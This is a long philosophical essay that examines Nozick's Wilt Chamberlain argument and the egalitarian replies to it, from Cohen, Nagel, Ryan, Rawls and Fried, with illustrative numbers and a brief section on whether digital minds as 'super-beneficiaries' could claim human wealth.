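# Egalitarian replies to the Wilt Chamberlain argument, and what they imply for sharing human wealth with digital minds

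## The Chamberlain argument and the theory behind it

The Wilt Chamberlain argument is a thought experiment in political philosophy against the idea that a just society must keep people's wealth in line with some standard, such as equality or need. Robert Nozick (1938–2002), a philosopher at Harvard, published it in 1974 in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which defends a state limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing their contracts. Philosophers who share this view of the state are usually called libertarians. The argument's opponents are egalitarians, who think that justice limits how unequal people's holdings may become. John Rawls had set out the leading egalitarian theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he held that society's basic institutions should make the prospects of its worst-off members as good as possible. Nozick never responded to his many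 critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, so libertarian replies to them must come from other writers or from the book itself.

### The story

Nozick asks his readers to suppose that their society has achieved whatever distribution of wealth they think most just, which he calls D1. Chamberlain, a basketball star in great demand, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every home ticket. The fans cheerfully drop this money into a separate box with his name on it, because seeing him play is worth the whole price to them. One million people come over the season, which earns Chamberlain $250,000, a larger sum than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2 and asks what could be unjust about it.

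Suppose D1 was strict equality, with everyone holding $10,000 (an invented figure). Ignoring the rest of the ticket price, every fan ends the season with $9,999.75 and Chamberlain ends it with $260,000. The distribution is no longer equal, though each fan has lost only 25 cents.

Sanchez (2011), in *What's Really Wrong with the Wilt Chamberlain Argument?*, points out that the $250,000 in Nozick's example matches the salary for which Chamberlain had recently signed with the Los Angeles Lakers, and that critics of inequality liked to cite athletes' pay as an absurdity of the market. He guesses that Nozick deliberately chose a case his opponents already disliked.

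Nozick also sets the story in a socialist society where everyone has what they need. After the day's assigned work, Chamberlain (or a skilled juggler) puts on extra shows for money. People would still want to earn more, since they care about things besides needs. Nozick himself would like the resources of Harvard's Widener Library in his back yard, which no society will include in anyone's regular allotment. The inequality would not be limited to entertainers. Someone could melt down a few possessions, build a machine from the metal, offer a weekly philosophy lecture to whoever cranks the handle, and trade what the machine makes. Private ownership of the means of production would then arise from the shares that the socialist distribution had assigned. Nozick writes that the society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults" to prevent this.

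### The entitlement theory

Nozick prefers the word "holdings" to "distribution", because "distribution" suggests that somebody hands out the shares. He argues that in a free society nobody does this, just as nobody assigns spouses. People get things from each other through exchange or as gifts. According to his entitlement theory, holdings are just if they arose through just acquisition, just transfer or the correction of past injustice.

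Acquisition concerns how a thing that nobody owns comes to belong to someone. Transfer concerns how it passes from one owner to the next, through voluntary exchange or gift and without fraud. If everyone had always followed the rules for both, people would be entitled to whatever they had justly acquired or justly received from someone entitled to it, and to nothing else. But people have stolen, defrauded and enslaved, so Nozick adds a principle of rectification, which would use the best available estimate of what people would now hold had those wrongs not happened.

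Nozick sums up the core of this theory in one sentence: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He compares this just-steps principle to logic. Rules of just transfer preserve justice from one distribution to the next, as valid rules of inference preserve truth from premises to conclusion, however long the chain. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, since a statement is true if someone *could* have deduced it from true premises, but the fact that a holding could have come about justly does not make it just. A thief's victims could have given him the goods, but they did not, so he has no title to them.

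Nozick does not say exactly what counts as a just step. He calls each of his principles a complicated truth and declines to formulate any of them. *Nozick on Justice* (2024), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains this as strategy, since if every rival theory requires intolerable restrictions of liberty, the entitlement theory wins whatever its details turn out to be. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher and one of Nozick's main critics, took just steps to be human actions free of injustice and offered a counterexample. A rolling pin rolls downhill out of one kitchen into another, whose owner honestly mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the pin surely has not changed owners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Nozick meant steps with the power to confer a title, such as an informed and voluntary exchange, but concedes that he never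 explains where this power comes from. This answer deals with the rolling pin but leaves readers to judge by intuition which steps confer a title, and buying a ticket is about as clear a case as those intuitions offer.

The theory is historical, meaning that whether a holding is just depends on how it came about. In other theories, justice depends only on who has what. To show what such theories miss, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three possible distributions of income among three people and then gives a history for each.

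| A | B | C | Total | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | B and C exploit A, much as slaveholders would, one week a month |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | B holds A as a slave, with C as overseer |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | A is free |

Someone who wants the largest total must choose the distribution in which A is a slave. If they look only at the numbers, an egalitarian and someone who applies Rawls's rule about the worst off must both choose the one in which A is partly enslaved. The example is good evidence that history matters but much weaker evidence that nothing else does, since an egalitarian can condemn slavery as a wrong in itself and still care about the size of shares.

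Under a patterned principle, a distribution is just only if shares match some measure, such as equality, need or desert. Some patterned principles take account of the past. Reward according to moral merit, for example, depends on what people have done, but it still requires their total shares to match their merit. The entitlement theory requires no such match. People earn wages, win bets, inherit, find things or receive gifts from admirers, so each holding can be explained by how it arose, even though the overall distribution fits no pattern. Nozick summarizes the theory, in what he admits is a great simplification, as "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen."

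### The premises

Nozick does not number his premises. Put in order, they come to this:

1. D1 is just.
2. D1 gives people full control of their shares, including the right to exchange them or give them away. *(Disputed.)*
3. The fans' payments to Chamberlain are voluntary. *(Disputed.)*
4. Third parties, meaning all those affected by the exchange who did not take part in it, keep the shares they had under D1. *(Disputed.)*
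5. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just, and voluntary payments out of shares that people fully control are just steps. *(Disputed.)*
6. Therefore D2 is just.
7. D2 does not fit the pattern of D1. Therefore a distribution can be just without fitting the pattern, and the patterned principle is false.

An egalitarian can readily accept premise 1, since the reader chose D1, but can question the others. D1 may have given people less than full control of their holdings. A fan who gladly pays for a game may not have agreed to everything that follows from a million such payments. People outside the exchange may keep all their money but lose something else that matters to them. Steps that are harmless individually may also add up to a harmful whole. Sanchez, who elsewhere defends Nozick against his critics, considers this perhaps the argument's most important weakness.

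If the premises hold, the argument defeats any proposed limit on inequality. Weltman, in *Robert Nozick's "Wilt Chamberlain" Argument for Libertarianism*, observes that a story like Chamberlain's could produce whatever amount of inequality someone considers too much. The argument would not show that actual fortunes are just, however, because it assumes a just starting distribution, and actual fortunes did not arise from one.

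Nozick anticipated that a defender of a pattern could write it into the rule of transfer, for instance by requiring anyone with more than the mean income to pass the excess to people below the mean. Every step would then be just and the pattern would survive. Nozick replied that no correct principle of transfer in a free society looks like that, which seems to Sanchez to assume the point in question. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in a comment on the essay, partly sided with Nozick. He said that if a theory implies that it is wrong to pay Chamberlain, that counts heavily against the theory. But he granted that a patterned theory need not imply this. It might hold only that the payments create a claim for some redistribution, which sounds much less strange.

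### Two conclusions that people run together

Nozick uses the story to argue that D2 is just and that no patterned principle can stay satisfied for long without continuous interference in people's lives. People who are free to trade and give will keep disturbing the pattern, so a state that wants to preserve it must either stop the transfers or take back some of what people transferred. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy insists, Nozick is not accusing patterned theorists of forbidding the sale. They can let the fans pay and tax Chamberlain afterwards. The lecture notes from Pomona College omit this option when they describe the charge as one of preventing people from paying to watch basketball.

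The interference claim seems plainly right as a prediction about equality. Nozick argues that people would preserve a pattern of their own accord only if all of them wanted it more than anything else, knew which of their own actions would upset it, and could coordinate with strangers far away. He allows that some very weak patterns might survive free exchange, but conjectures, without proof, that the entitlement system satisfies any such pattern anyway.

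Nozick does draw support from a formal result of the economist Amartya Sen. Take four possible states of society, W, X, Y and Z, and two people. Person A ranks them W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and person B ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Suppose that A has the right to decide between X and Y, and B between Z and W. Both prefer W to X and Y to Z, so a social ranking that respects unanimity must do the same. A's right puts X above Y, and B's right puts Z above W. No consistent ranking is possible, because W is above X, X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W. Nozick avoids this problem by denying that rights help determine a social ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first and society chooses among the options that remain, so any pattern must be compatible with what people have already done with their holdings. This is a reasonable account of rights, but it favours Nozick only if people's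 rights over their holdings are as broad as premise 2 makes them.

As Sanchez argues, how bad the interference is depends on whether D2 is just. If D2 is unjust, taxing Chamberlain resembles recovering stolen goods, which Nozick does not object to. His own minimal state also interferes continuously, whenever it polices property or undoes a fraud. Rawls answered the charge more directly, writing that under his principles the taxes are foreseeable and people earn their money knowing that they will owe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a state which tries to maximise the prospects of the worst off must keep revising its rules as the economy changes, and that nobody can foresee those revisions. Rawls accepted that adjustments are always necessary. This is a real drawback, but uncertainty about next year's tax rate is a much milder form of interference than "continuous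 interference" suggests.

Egalitarians can therefore accept that equality needs upkeep, and their replies mainly concern the claim that D2 is just.

### Why defenders think the argument is hard to escape

The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick*, a sympathetic introduction, argues that Nozick meant to show that patterned theories are internally inconsistent. It admits that if he had shown only that patterns restrict liberty, an egalitarian could accept the restriction. This is why he lets the reader choose the starting distribution, D1. His opponents cannot complain that the fans got their money unfairly, or that poverty left some people with no real choice, since D1 already contains whatever they think justice requires. They have to explain what is wrong with D2, the distribution after the fans have paid Chamberlain, while granting that D1 was just.

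Anyone who calls D2 unjust has to explain where the injustice came from. D1 was just, and no single ticket sale seems to have introduced any injustice. Saying that D2 is unjust because it doesn't match the pattern only restates the principle under discussion.

Defenders put the most weight on what it means to have a share. Under D1, everyone is supposedly entitled to what they hold, but the Fraser Institute asks what this can mean if people may not dispose of it as they choose. Someone who may keep $10,000 but may not pay it to anybody has been given very little, and defenders conclude that a right to a share that cannot be spent is not a right. Nozick adds that patterned principles let people spend on themselves but restrict what they do for others, because gifts upset the pattern, even within families. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,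 sums up the objection by saying that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

This argument is very strong against an outright ban on spending, but less strong against a tax. A fan who may buy any ticket she likes, knowing that Chamberlain will owe tax on the proceeds, still has a valuable right to her money. To rule out the tax, a defender of the argument has to show that her right to pay him includes his right to keep all of the money she pays.

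### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind running on computer hardware. Discussion of what humans might owe such minds assumes that they would have interests that matter morally, which nobody has established. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that would gain far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A principle that distributed wealth according to need or capacity for well-being could give such beings a claim to much of what humans own. If Nozick's argument succeeds, they would have no such claim to wealth that humans acquired justly, however much good the transfer would do. But the argument protects only holdings that were acquired and transferred justly throughout their history, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost every existing holding has plunder, enslavement or fraud somewhere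 in its past.

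## What the fans agree to when they pay

G. A. Cohen agrees with Nozick that nobody forces the fans to buy their tickets, but he thinks Nozick reads too much into the purchase. In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995), a 1977 paper that he revised as the first chapter of his book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, Cohen argues that a person may be willing to pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play without being willing for Chamberlain to have the 25 cents, let alone $250,000.

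The point about the single quarter is weak against Nozick's version of the story, because his fans drop their quarters into a box with Chamberlain's name on it and so know who gets them. But a fan's quarter is one millionth of what the box will hold at the end of the season, and paying it doesn't show what she thinks of Chamberlain getting the rest.

Cohen's fan compares two possible worlds. In both, she and all the other fans pay 25 cents each and see the games. In one, Chamberlain ends up with the whole quarter of a million dollars, and in the other he doesn't, perhaps because most of it goes to the public treasury. She can consistently prefer the second world, and her buying a ticket isn't evidence against this, since nobody offered her the choice. Her preference is different from the ordinary wish to have the goods and keep the money, which every buyer has and which doesn't make a sale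 any less voluntary.

Cohen's main reason why a fan might care about Chamberlain's wealth is that a large enough fortune gives its owner power over other people. He opens the chapter with a passage from the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, in which a man sells what he has made, hires a labourer with the money and comes to own considerably more than he spent, through exchanges that all look fair. Cohen says Nozick takes the point of view that Plekhanov describes. A socialist worries less about one rich athlete than about the class of owners that many such sales could bring back.

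Cohen admits that buyers in existing societies rarely care who gets their money, and he calls this unconcern irrational. That seems too harsh, since he also says that one person's quarter makes no appreciable difference if everyone else is going to pay anyway. A fan who wants to see the game therefore has little reason to think about where the quarter goes, which is a problem because the same is true of every other fan.

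### A million payments

The blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005), which defends Cohen, restates his reply as a collective action problem. In such a problem, each person does what is best for themselves, and they all end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose there are a million fans, and each one who buys a ticket gets enjoyment worth 40 cents more than its price. Suppose also that every payment to Chamberlain does 60 cents' worth of harm by adding to his fortune, and that this harm falls evenly on all the fans, whether or not they go to the game. The example leaves out everyone who isn't a fan. A single payment then does 0.00006 cents' worth of harm to each fan. The table gives one fan's gain or loss, to the nearest cent.

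| What the other fans do | She pays | She stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else pays | +40 | 0 |
| Half of them pay | +10 | −30 |
| All of them pay | −20 | −60 |

Each fan is 40 cents better off if she pays, whatever the others do. So they all pay, and each ends up 20 cents worse off than if none had.

More generally, let *g* be a fan's gain from going, *h* the total harm that one payment does, and *n* the number of fans. A fan who considers only her own interests will pay whenever *g* is greater than *h/n*, her share of the harm from her own payment. But if all the fans pay, they all lose whenever *h* is greater than *g*. With a gain of 40 cents and a million fans, both conditions hold for any harm between 40 cents and $400,000 per payment. In a crowd this large, fans' willingness to pay is almost no evidence about whether the result is good for them.

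The Fraser Institute's introduction to Nozick (Essential Scholars, 2023) says that nobody buys a ticket without thinking it worth the extra 25 cents, and this is true of every fan in the table. But each fan is comparing going to the game with staying home while the others go, and staying home would not spare her the effects of their payments.

The objection no longer applies if the harm is smaller. Suppose each payment did only 30 cents of harm. Each fan would still pay regardless of what the others did, and if they all paid, each would be 10 cents better off. They would all prefer D2 to a season without payments, so it would be odd to call the outcome a trap.

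In the story as Nozick tells it, the harm is probably less than 40 cents. If a million fans hold $10,000 each, they own $10 billion together, and Chamberlain's $250,000 is 0.0025 per cent of that. It is hard to believe that a fan would give up 60 cents, more than twice what she paid him, to prevent this. A thousand Chamberlains would hold $250 million, or 2.5 per cent, and a few generations of investment and inheritance could make that share much larger. Cohen's reply therefore matters more for Nozick's general conclusion, which puts no limit on such sales, than for a single season of basketball.

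Libertarians can also point out that the fans are not the only people in the example. Together the fans lose $200,000, while Chamberlain gains $250,000, so he could pay every fan 20 cents in compensation and still be $50,000 ahead. Competing shopkeepers are in much the same position as the fans. Each does better to cut her prices whatever the others do, but when they all cut prices, they all earn less and their customers benefit. Few people think this wrongs the shopkeepers or entitles them to fix prices. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the structure of the example is enough to show an injustice. An egalitarian has to add that the fans, unlike the shopkeepers, lose something they could reasonably demand to keep.

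### When just steps lead to an unjust result

Nozick could also answer that the fans' preferences don't matter. They had just holdings and made just payments, so by the just-steps principle D2 is just even if they dislike it. Cohen complains in *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, the second chapter of his book, that Nozick is so confident of this principle that he applies it without arguing for it. Cohen treats whether a transaction is just and whether its result is just as separate questions, and offers cases in which the answers differ.

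One example is the rolling pin that ends up in a neighbour's kitchen through no one's fault. *Just Transfer* (2005), another post on the same blog, describes a similar accident in which two people compare stones and mix them up, so that one goes home with the other's diamond and leaves a piece of glass behind. Neither has done anything wrong, yet each now has the other's property. In both cases, libertarians can reply that nobody agreed to an exchange that could transfer ownership.

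They can't say this about Cohen's other case. One person sells another a diamond at a low price when both believe it is glass. The buyer later learns that it is a diamond and keeps it. *Just Transfer* quotes Cohen as saying that "few would think that justice is fully served", although nobody acted unjustly in making the sale.

A reader of the post objected that the buyer does act unjustly, by not telling the seller once he learns the truth. But if the sale gave him full title to the diamond, it is hard to see why he would owe her more than courtesy. If he must return it or share its value, she kept some claim to it after the sale, so a voluntary exchange without force or fraud did not transfer full title.

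Opinion on such sales is more divided than Cohen suggests. In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a jeweller keep an uncut diamond worth about $700 that he had bought for a dollar, when neither party knew what it was. Two years later, in *Sherwood v. Walker*, the Supreme Court of Michigan let the sellers of a supposedly barren cow cancel the sale when she turned out to be pregnant.

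The obvious repair is to exclude accidents and mistakes from the just steps. *Just Transfer* replies that this would make the principle politically useless, because accidents and ignorance are so common that the principle would no longer justify actual markets. This reply has some force, because on a historical theory one faulty transfer puts every later title in doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that one transfer in a hundred involved a serious mistake. A holding that had changed hands a hundred times would then have only about a 37 per cent chance of a clean history. *Just Transfer* also objects that voluntary exchange doesn't guarantee people what they deserve, but Nozick never claimed that it did.

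The repair barely weakens Nozick's argument about Chamberlain. The fans know what they are buying, unlike the people who traded the diamond, who were wrong about what it was. The fans may not know how much money Chamberlain will have at the end of the season, or what he will do with it, but those are consequences of the sale. Cohen's diamond is a good counterexample to the principle as Nozick states it, but it does not refute the narrower principle that people who exchange what they own, and know what they are exchanging, pass on good titles.

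The narrower principle gives Chamberlain a good title to each quarter. To conclude that D2 is just, Nozick must add that a distribution is just, however unequal, if everyone has a good title to everything they hold. This is the main claim of the entitlement theory, and an egalitarian who insists on judging the resulting distribution separately does not yet have a reason to accept it.

### Consent to a contract and consent to its effects

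The most direct libertarian reply to Cohen is that an ordinary contract can be valid even if the people who make it do not consent to all of its effects. Someone who hires a plumber agrees to pay him, but she need not approve of his becoming the richest person on the street. If the payment were valid only when she approved of everything that followed from it, he could never be sure that the money was his.

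This seems right, and Cohen's defenders can accept much of it. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* grants that the fans should be free to spend their quarters on the game, and denies only that this gives Chamberlain a right to receive the payment. On that view the purchase is valid, but how much of the money he may keep depends on what kind of rights people had in D1.

But Nozick uses the fans' consent to show more than that Chamberlain is entitled to the quarters. He says that people "voluntarily moved" from D1 to D2, which makes D2 sound like something they chose. Each fan chose only to pay Chamberlain 25 cents. Her payment alone didn't move the society from D1 to D2, and keeping her money wouldn't have stopped the move. This doesn't affect libertarians who defend D2 because Chamberlain has a good title to every quarter. However, ticket sales don't show that people wanted D2, so libertarians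 who defend it on that ground need other evidence.

Cohen shows that fans could pay and still dislike the result, so their payments don't prove that they approve of it. He doesn't show that any actual crowd feels this way. The reader chose the starting distribution, D1, but the people who live under it may not care about equality. When *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* considers fans who care more about basketball than about equality, it stops relying on what the fans want and turns to the effects on people outside the exchange.

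### Staying away or agreeing to a limit

Telling a fan who dislikes the prospect of a rich Chamberlain to stay at home is a poor answer to her objection. On the numbers above, she would give up 40 cents of enjoyment to reduce his fortune by 25 cents, a reduction worth practically nothing to her.

She might do better to look for an agreement. *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* describes each fan as willing to boycott the games if she had some guarantee that enough others would join her. That problem would be fairly easy to solve, because the fans would need only the guarantee. The fans in the table have a harder problem. Each of them does better to go even if she is guaranteed that nobody else will, so they need some way to hold one another to the agreement.

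Suppose the fans draw up a contract to stay away from the games, which takes effect only if all one million sign. Each fan then does better to sign, since a single refusal would bring back the 20-cent loss. But one fan who doesn't mind the inequality, or who hopes the others will pay her to sign, can block the contract. If it needs only 900,000 signatures, a single refusal can't block it, but then everyone would like to be among the 100,000 who don't sign. Those people could go to the games and come out 34 cents ahead, while each signatory would lose 6 cents.

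A million strangers could therefore agree voluntarily, but they are unlikely to. Cohen proposes a convention against such payments or, more simply, a "democratically authorized taxation system which maintains wealth differentials within acceptable limits". People could then buy whatever tickets they liked without risking the equality they value.

Suppose the state takes 80 per cent of Chamberlain's $250,000 and divides it equally among the fans, and the harm falls in proportion to what he keeps. Each fan gets 40 cents of enjoyment, suffers 12 cents of harm and receives 20 cents back, for a total gain of 48 cents. Chamberlain keeps $50,000. The fans gain this much only if he still plays. Cohen sets that question aside, remarking that anyone who thinks he obviously wouldn't must misunderstand human nature, basketball or both. But it isn't obvious that he would play either, and if he refused,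 none of the fans would get to watch him.

Nozick argued against forcing people to contribute to a scheme merely because they benefit from it. In his example, your neighbours find a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to run it, telling stories or playing records. You enjoy listening from your window, and your day comes after 138 others have taken their turns. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, because other people can't put you under an obligation just by giving you benefits you never asked for. By the same reasoning, a majority of fans may not force the rest to support equality merely because the rest would gain from it too.

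Elsewhere in the book, however, Nozick sometimes treats a right as a claim to full compensation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so that others may override it without consent if they make up the loss. On the encyclopedia's account, this would allow a state to tax people for police protection if the protection was worth at least as much to each of them as the tax. Asking everyone first would not be feasible, since many would refuse to pay in the hope of enjoying safer streets at their neighbours' expense. Nozick did not take this route himself. But for fans who want a limit on great fortunes, nobody can enjoy that limit without everyone else enjoying it too, which is the same feature that makes police protection hard to sell.

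The comparison only partly helps Cohen. It could justify a scheme that binds the fans if they all gained from it. But Chamberlain loses $200,000 under the tax and gets nothing that makes up for it, so Nozick's test would forbid taking the money from him. The fans' votes don't settle the matter either, because even fans who don't mind inequality would vote for a tax that lets them see the game and gives them 20 cents back.

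An egalitarian might reply that the tax only produces the result the fans would have reached if they could have bargained as a group. They could have offered Chamberlain $50,000 for the season, and he has no right to a better offer. But a libertarian can answer, as Nozick did about the thief, that what people could have agreed to does not determine who owns what. The fans in fact paid Chamberlain more. Their regrets don't show that he was never entitled to keep the whole $250,000, which egalitarians need to show to justify the tax.

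### What a fully informed fan would do

Libertarians rightly object that most trade would be void if an exchange preserved justice only when both parties would still have made it knowing everything that would follow. Someone impressed by Cohen's diamond might want this stricter rule. But people who sell shares shortly before the price rises would usually not have sold them had they known, and the same is true of people who buy a house in a street that later becomes noisy or take a job at a firm that closes. Nobody could rely on owning anything if later disappointment could undo a sale.

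A more modest rule would undo sales only when the parties were wrong about the thing they were exchanging, or when one had deceived the other. That would void few purchases, and it would leave the ticket sales alone. (It would also leave open what to say about a seller who had engineered the buyers' wish to buy.)

The strict rule would not help Cohen in any case. Even if a fan in the table knew that all the others would pay, that Chamberlain would end up with $250,000, and that she would be 20 cents worse off than if nobody had gone, she would still buy her ticket, because otherwise she would be 60 cents worse off instead of 20. She would sensibly say yes if asked whether she would pay, and no if asked whether everyone should be allowed to pay without limit. Nozick's story records only her answer to the first question.

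So the fan who objects to D2 is objecting to 999,999 purchases by other people, to which she is a third party, and not to her own. The part of Cohen's reply that survives is that nobody agreed to D2, so an egalitarian may criticise it without overriding a choice the fans made. But a libertarian will answer that the fan has no say over how other people spend their quarters. To meet that answer, the egalitarian has to show that their payments together harm her in a way she is entitled to complain about.

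Nozick's sympathisers cannot rule this out merely because each payment is harmless. Sanchez describes thousands of factories whose emissions each make no perceptible difference to the air but together cause an ecological catastrophe. He thinks that if the owners could foresee this from solid science and carried on without agreeing to any limits, they acted wrongly, even on a libertarian view, because of their emissions' combined effect. He concludes that libertarians can deny that inequality is a harm of this kind, but cannot claim as a general rule that the combined effect of many actions never counts against each of them.

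In the comments on his essay, Sanchez distinguishes combined effects that violate rights from those that don't. If pollution killed everyone, the polluters would have violated people's rights, perhaps without knowing it. If humanity died out because everyone had converted to a religion that preached celibacy, he doubts that anyone could rightly have used force to prevent it.

To decide whether Chamberlain's fortune is more like the pollution or the celibacy, it helps to imagine one person causing the whole effect. A factory owner who released all the pollution would plainly violate his neighbours' rights, but a rich admirer who gave Chamberlain $250,000 would not seem to violate anyone's. This suggests that a million small payments don't either. The comparison helps libertarians less when the gift is large enough to buy most of the land or most of the newspapers.

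## What the starting shares entitle people to do

So far we have assumed that the fans own their quarters outright. Nozick needs this assumption, because if the shares under D1 came with conditions, Chamberlain received the money subject to those conditions. Several critics object that he never justified it. They think the argument is circular, since Nozick can get from D1 to D2 only by building libertarian property rights into D1 from the start.

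The philosopher Thomas Nagel made this charge in 1975 in *Libertarianism without Foundations*, a review of Nozick's book. Nagel thought Nozick had misunderstood what people would own in an egalitarian society. Their rights over their shares would be limited rather than absolute. They would have the right to use, spend and trade what they hold, subject to taxes that keep the overall distribution within bounds.

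The philosopher Cheyney Ryan applied much the same thought to liberty in *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (1977). Nozick objects to patterned principles because enforcing them restricts what people may do with their holdings. But a restriction wrongs a person only if she had a right to do what it prevents. A tenant may live in her flat but not sell it, and few people would say this violates her liberty, because she never had the right to sell it. On Ryan's view, Nozick first has to show that people have full private property in their shares, which socialists deny.

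### A 40 per cent tax

Suppose the rules of D1 include a 40 per cent tax on whatever people earn on top of their original share. The fans know this, and so does Chamberlain when he signs his contract. The box with his name on it holds $250,000 at the end of the season. He pays $100,000 in tax and keeps $150,000. The state divides the tax among the million fans, who get 10 cents each.

| | D1 | D2, no tax | After the tax |
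|---|---|---|---|
| Each fan | $10,000 | $9,999.75 | $9,999.85 |
| Chamberlain | $10,000 | $260,000 | $160,000 |

Every fan still sees the game. The state has not blocked or reversed any sale, and Chamberlain ends up 16 times as rich as a fan instead of 26 times.

The tax does reduce the fans' power to benefit Chamberlain. A fan who wants him to keep 25 cents has to pay nearly 42. That hardly matters to someone paying to watch basketball, but it would matter to an admirer who wanted to give him a present, or to a parent with savings to pass on. Nozick's complaint that patterned principles restrict what people do for others is therefore stronger against taxes on gifts than against a tax on ticket money.

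Rodgers and Rodgers (2017), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, call the result of such a tax D3 and argue that egalitarians who accept it concede something to Nozick. If both D1 and D3 are just, the egalitarian's principle no longer picks out a single just distribution. Egalitarians can avoid this concession only if they would take Chamberlain's entire gain and go back to D1. Rodgers and Rodgers are right, and Nozick's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that shares must be strictly equal at every moment. But a principle can allow a range of distributions. If it said that nobody may hold more than 20 times as much as anyone else, D1 and D3 would both satisfy it and D2 would not.

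An egalitarian could also apply the pattern to whole lives instead of to the day after the season ends. Weltman, drawing on the philosopher David Schmidtz, suggests taxing Chamberlain a little extra each year and spending the money on the least wealthy. But a small tax can maintain the pattern only if fortunes grow slowly. Over forty years, a 5 per cent annual tax would reduce an extra $250,000 to about $32,000 if he left the money uninvested, but only to about $226,000 if he earned a 5 per cent annual return.

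### Rawls on background justice

Rawls gave egalitarians a reason to want shares of this limited kind. Each agreement people make may be fair, but over decades the combined results can mean that later agreements are no longer free or fair. As *The Limits of Background Justice* (2014) puts the argument, people can follow all the libertarian rules for transactions and still produce inequalities that undermine those transactions. For example, one family in a valley might gradually buy up every employer, always at a fair price. A worker who then signs a contract there follows the same rules as her grandmother did, but she has no other employer to bargain with.

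Rawls used the term "background justice" for the fair conditions that institutions have to maintain while people go about their business. He proposed a division of labour between institutions and individuals. Individuals need to follow only simple rules, such as keeping their contracts and not defrauding anyone, because they cannot work out how each purchase will affect the economy in fifty years. The tax system and inheritance law deal with the cumulative effects, so a fan can buy her ticket without worrying about equality.

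On this account, people own whatever the whole system of rules, including taxes, leaves them. National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* explains that for Rawls the social contract specifies people's rights, which therefore depend on what a fair contract would contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick holds that rights come before any contract and limit what institutions may do. This is their main disagreement, and the Chamberlain story does not help settle it, because readers who think like Rawls will build the tax into D1 and those who think like Nozick will leave it out.

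Rawls's list of basic liberties includes a right to hold personal property, but not a right to keep everything one can earn by trading. Some libertarians think he contradicts himself. The Fraser Institute's introduction to Nozick (Essential Scholars, 2023) argues that the taxes required by Rawls's rule about the worst off would violate people's equal basic rights. They would do so only if the right to keep everything one earns by trading were added to his list. *Liberty, Equality, and the Wilt Chamberlain Argument* (Fernando, 2022) reports that political philosophers have lately tended to side with Rawls on this point.

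Background justice gives the state a reason to tax the rich only when inequality is large enough, or likely to become large enough, to make people's later agreements unfair. One athlete whose pay for the season comes to 0.0025 per cent of his society's wealth does not pose that threat. Rawls can answer that tax rules have to be general and in place before inequality grows that large. That seems fair, but the right rate then depends on evidence about the effects of many such fortunes.

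### Fried on the right to keep the price

Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, raised a separate problem. Nozick complained that theories of justice think only about who should receive things and ignore the people who give them. Fried (1995), in *Wilt Chamberlain Revisited*, argued more or less the reverse, that a fan's right to give her money away does not settle how much of it the recipient may keep. Ordinary cases bear her out. I may own a watch and be free to give it to anyone I like, but if I give it to a government minister, the rules of her office may require her to hand it over to the state. (A libertarian will say that the minister accepted those rules when she took the job. Chamberlain accepted no such rules, unless D1 contained them.)

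Suppose Chamberlain would have played the season for $50,000 but would have done something else for any less. The other $200,000 of his $250,000 is what economists call rent, the part of a payment above the least the recipient would have accepted. The fans pay it because there is only one Chamberlain, though he would play without it. A 40 per cent tax on the full amount leaves him with $150,000, three times the least he would accept, so he plays the same season with or without the tax. Nozick has to explain why the $200,000 belongs to Chamberlain, and Fried questions the step "the fans gave it to him".

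She also imagined Chamberlain as a landowner who buys a plot in Manhattan for $10,000 and sees its value rise to $250,000. This case is easier for her than basketball, because the landowner does nothing to produce the gain.

A tax collector would struggle to take only the rent, because only Chamberlain knows that he would play for $50,000, and he has an incentive to name a higher figure. A flat tax will sometimes take more than the rent. Suppose a teammate earns $30,000 and would quit if he kept less than $20,000. If the tax leaves him $18,000, he quits, and the fans lose a player they were happy to pay for.

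The more serious difficulty is that the fans also collect something very like rent. On the figures used earlier, a ticket gives each of them 40 cents' worth of enjoyment beyond its price, or $400,000 in total. They did no more to earn this than Chamberlain did to earn his $200,000. If an unearned gain from trade does not belong to the person who receives it, the fans' gain doesn't belong to them either. Fried could accept this and say that neither side has a natural claim to what trade creates, so a society has to choose rules for dividing it. But then she has shown only that the $200,000 is not obviously Chamberlain's, and she still needs another argument that the public may take it.

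Fried's libertarian critic Liberty Fitz-Claridge (2015), in *"Wilt Chamberlain Revisited" Revisited*, objects that Fried's conclusion does not follow from the principles of ownership she accepts. Fried accepts, at least for the sake of argument, the broadly Lockean view that people can come to own things through their labour, but she says that owners have a right to the physical things and not to their "surplus value", which comes from scarcity. One way to see the difficulty is that the price of Chamberlain's playing is simply what the fans decided to hand over, not a second object, attached to his labour, that somebody else could have owned all along.

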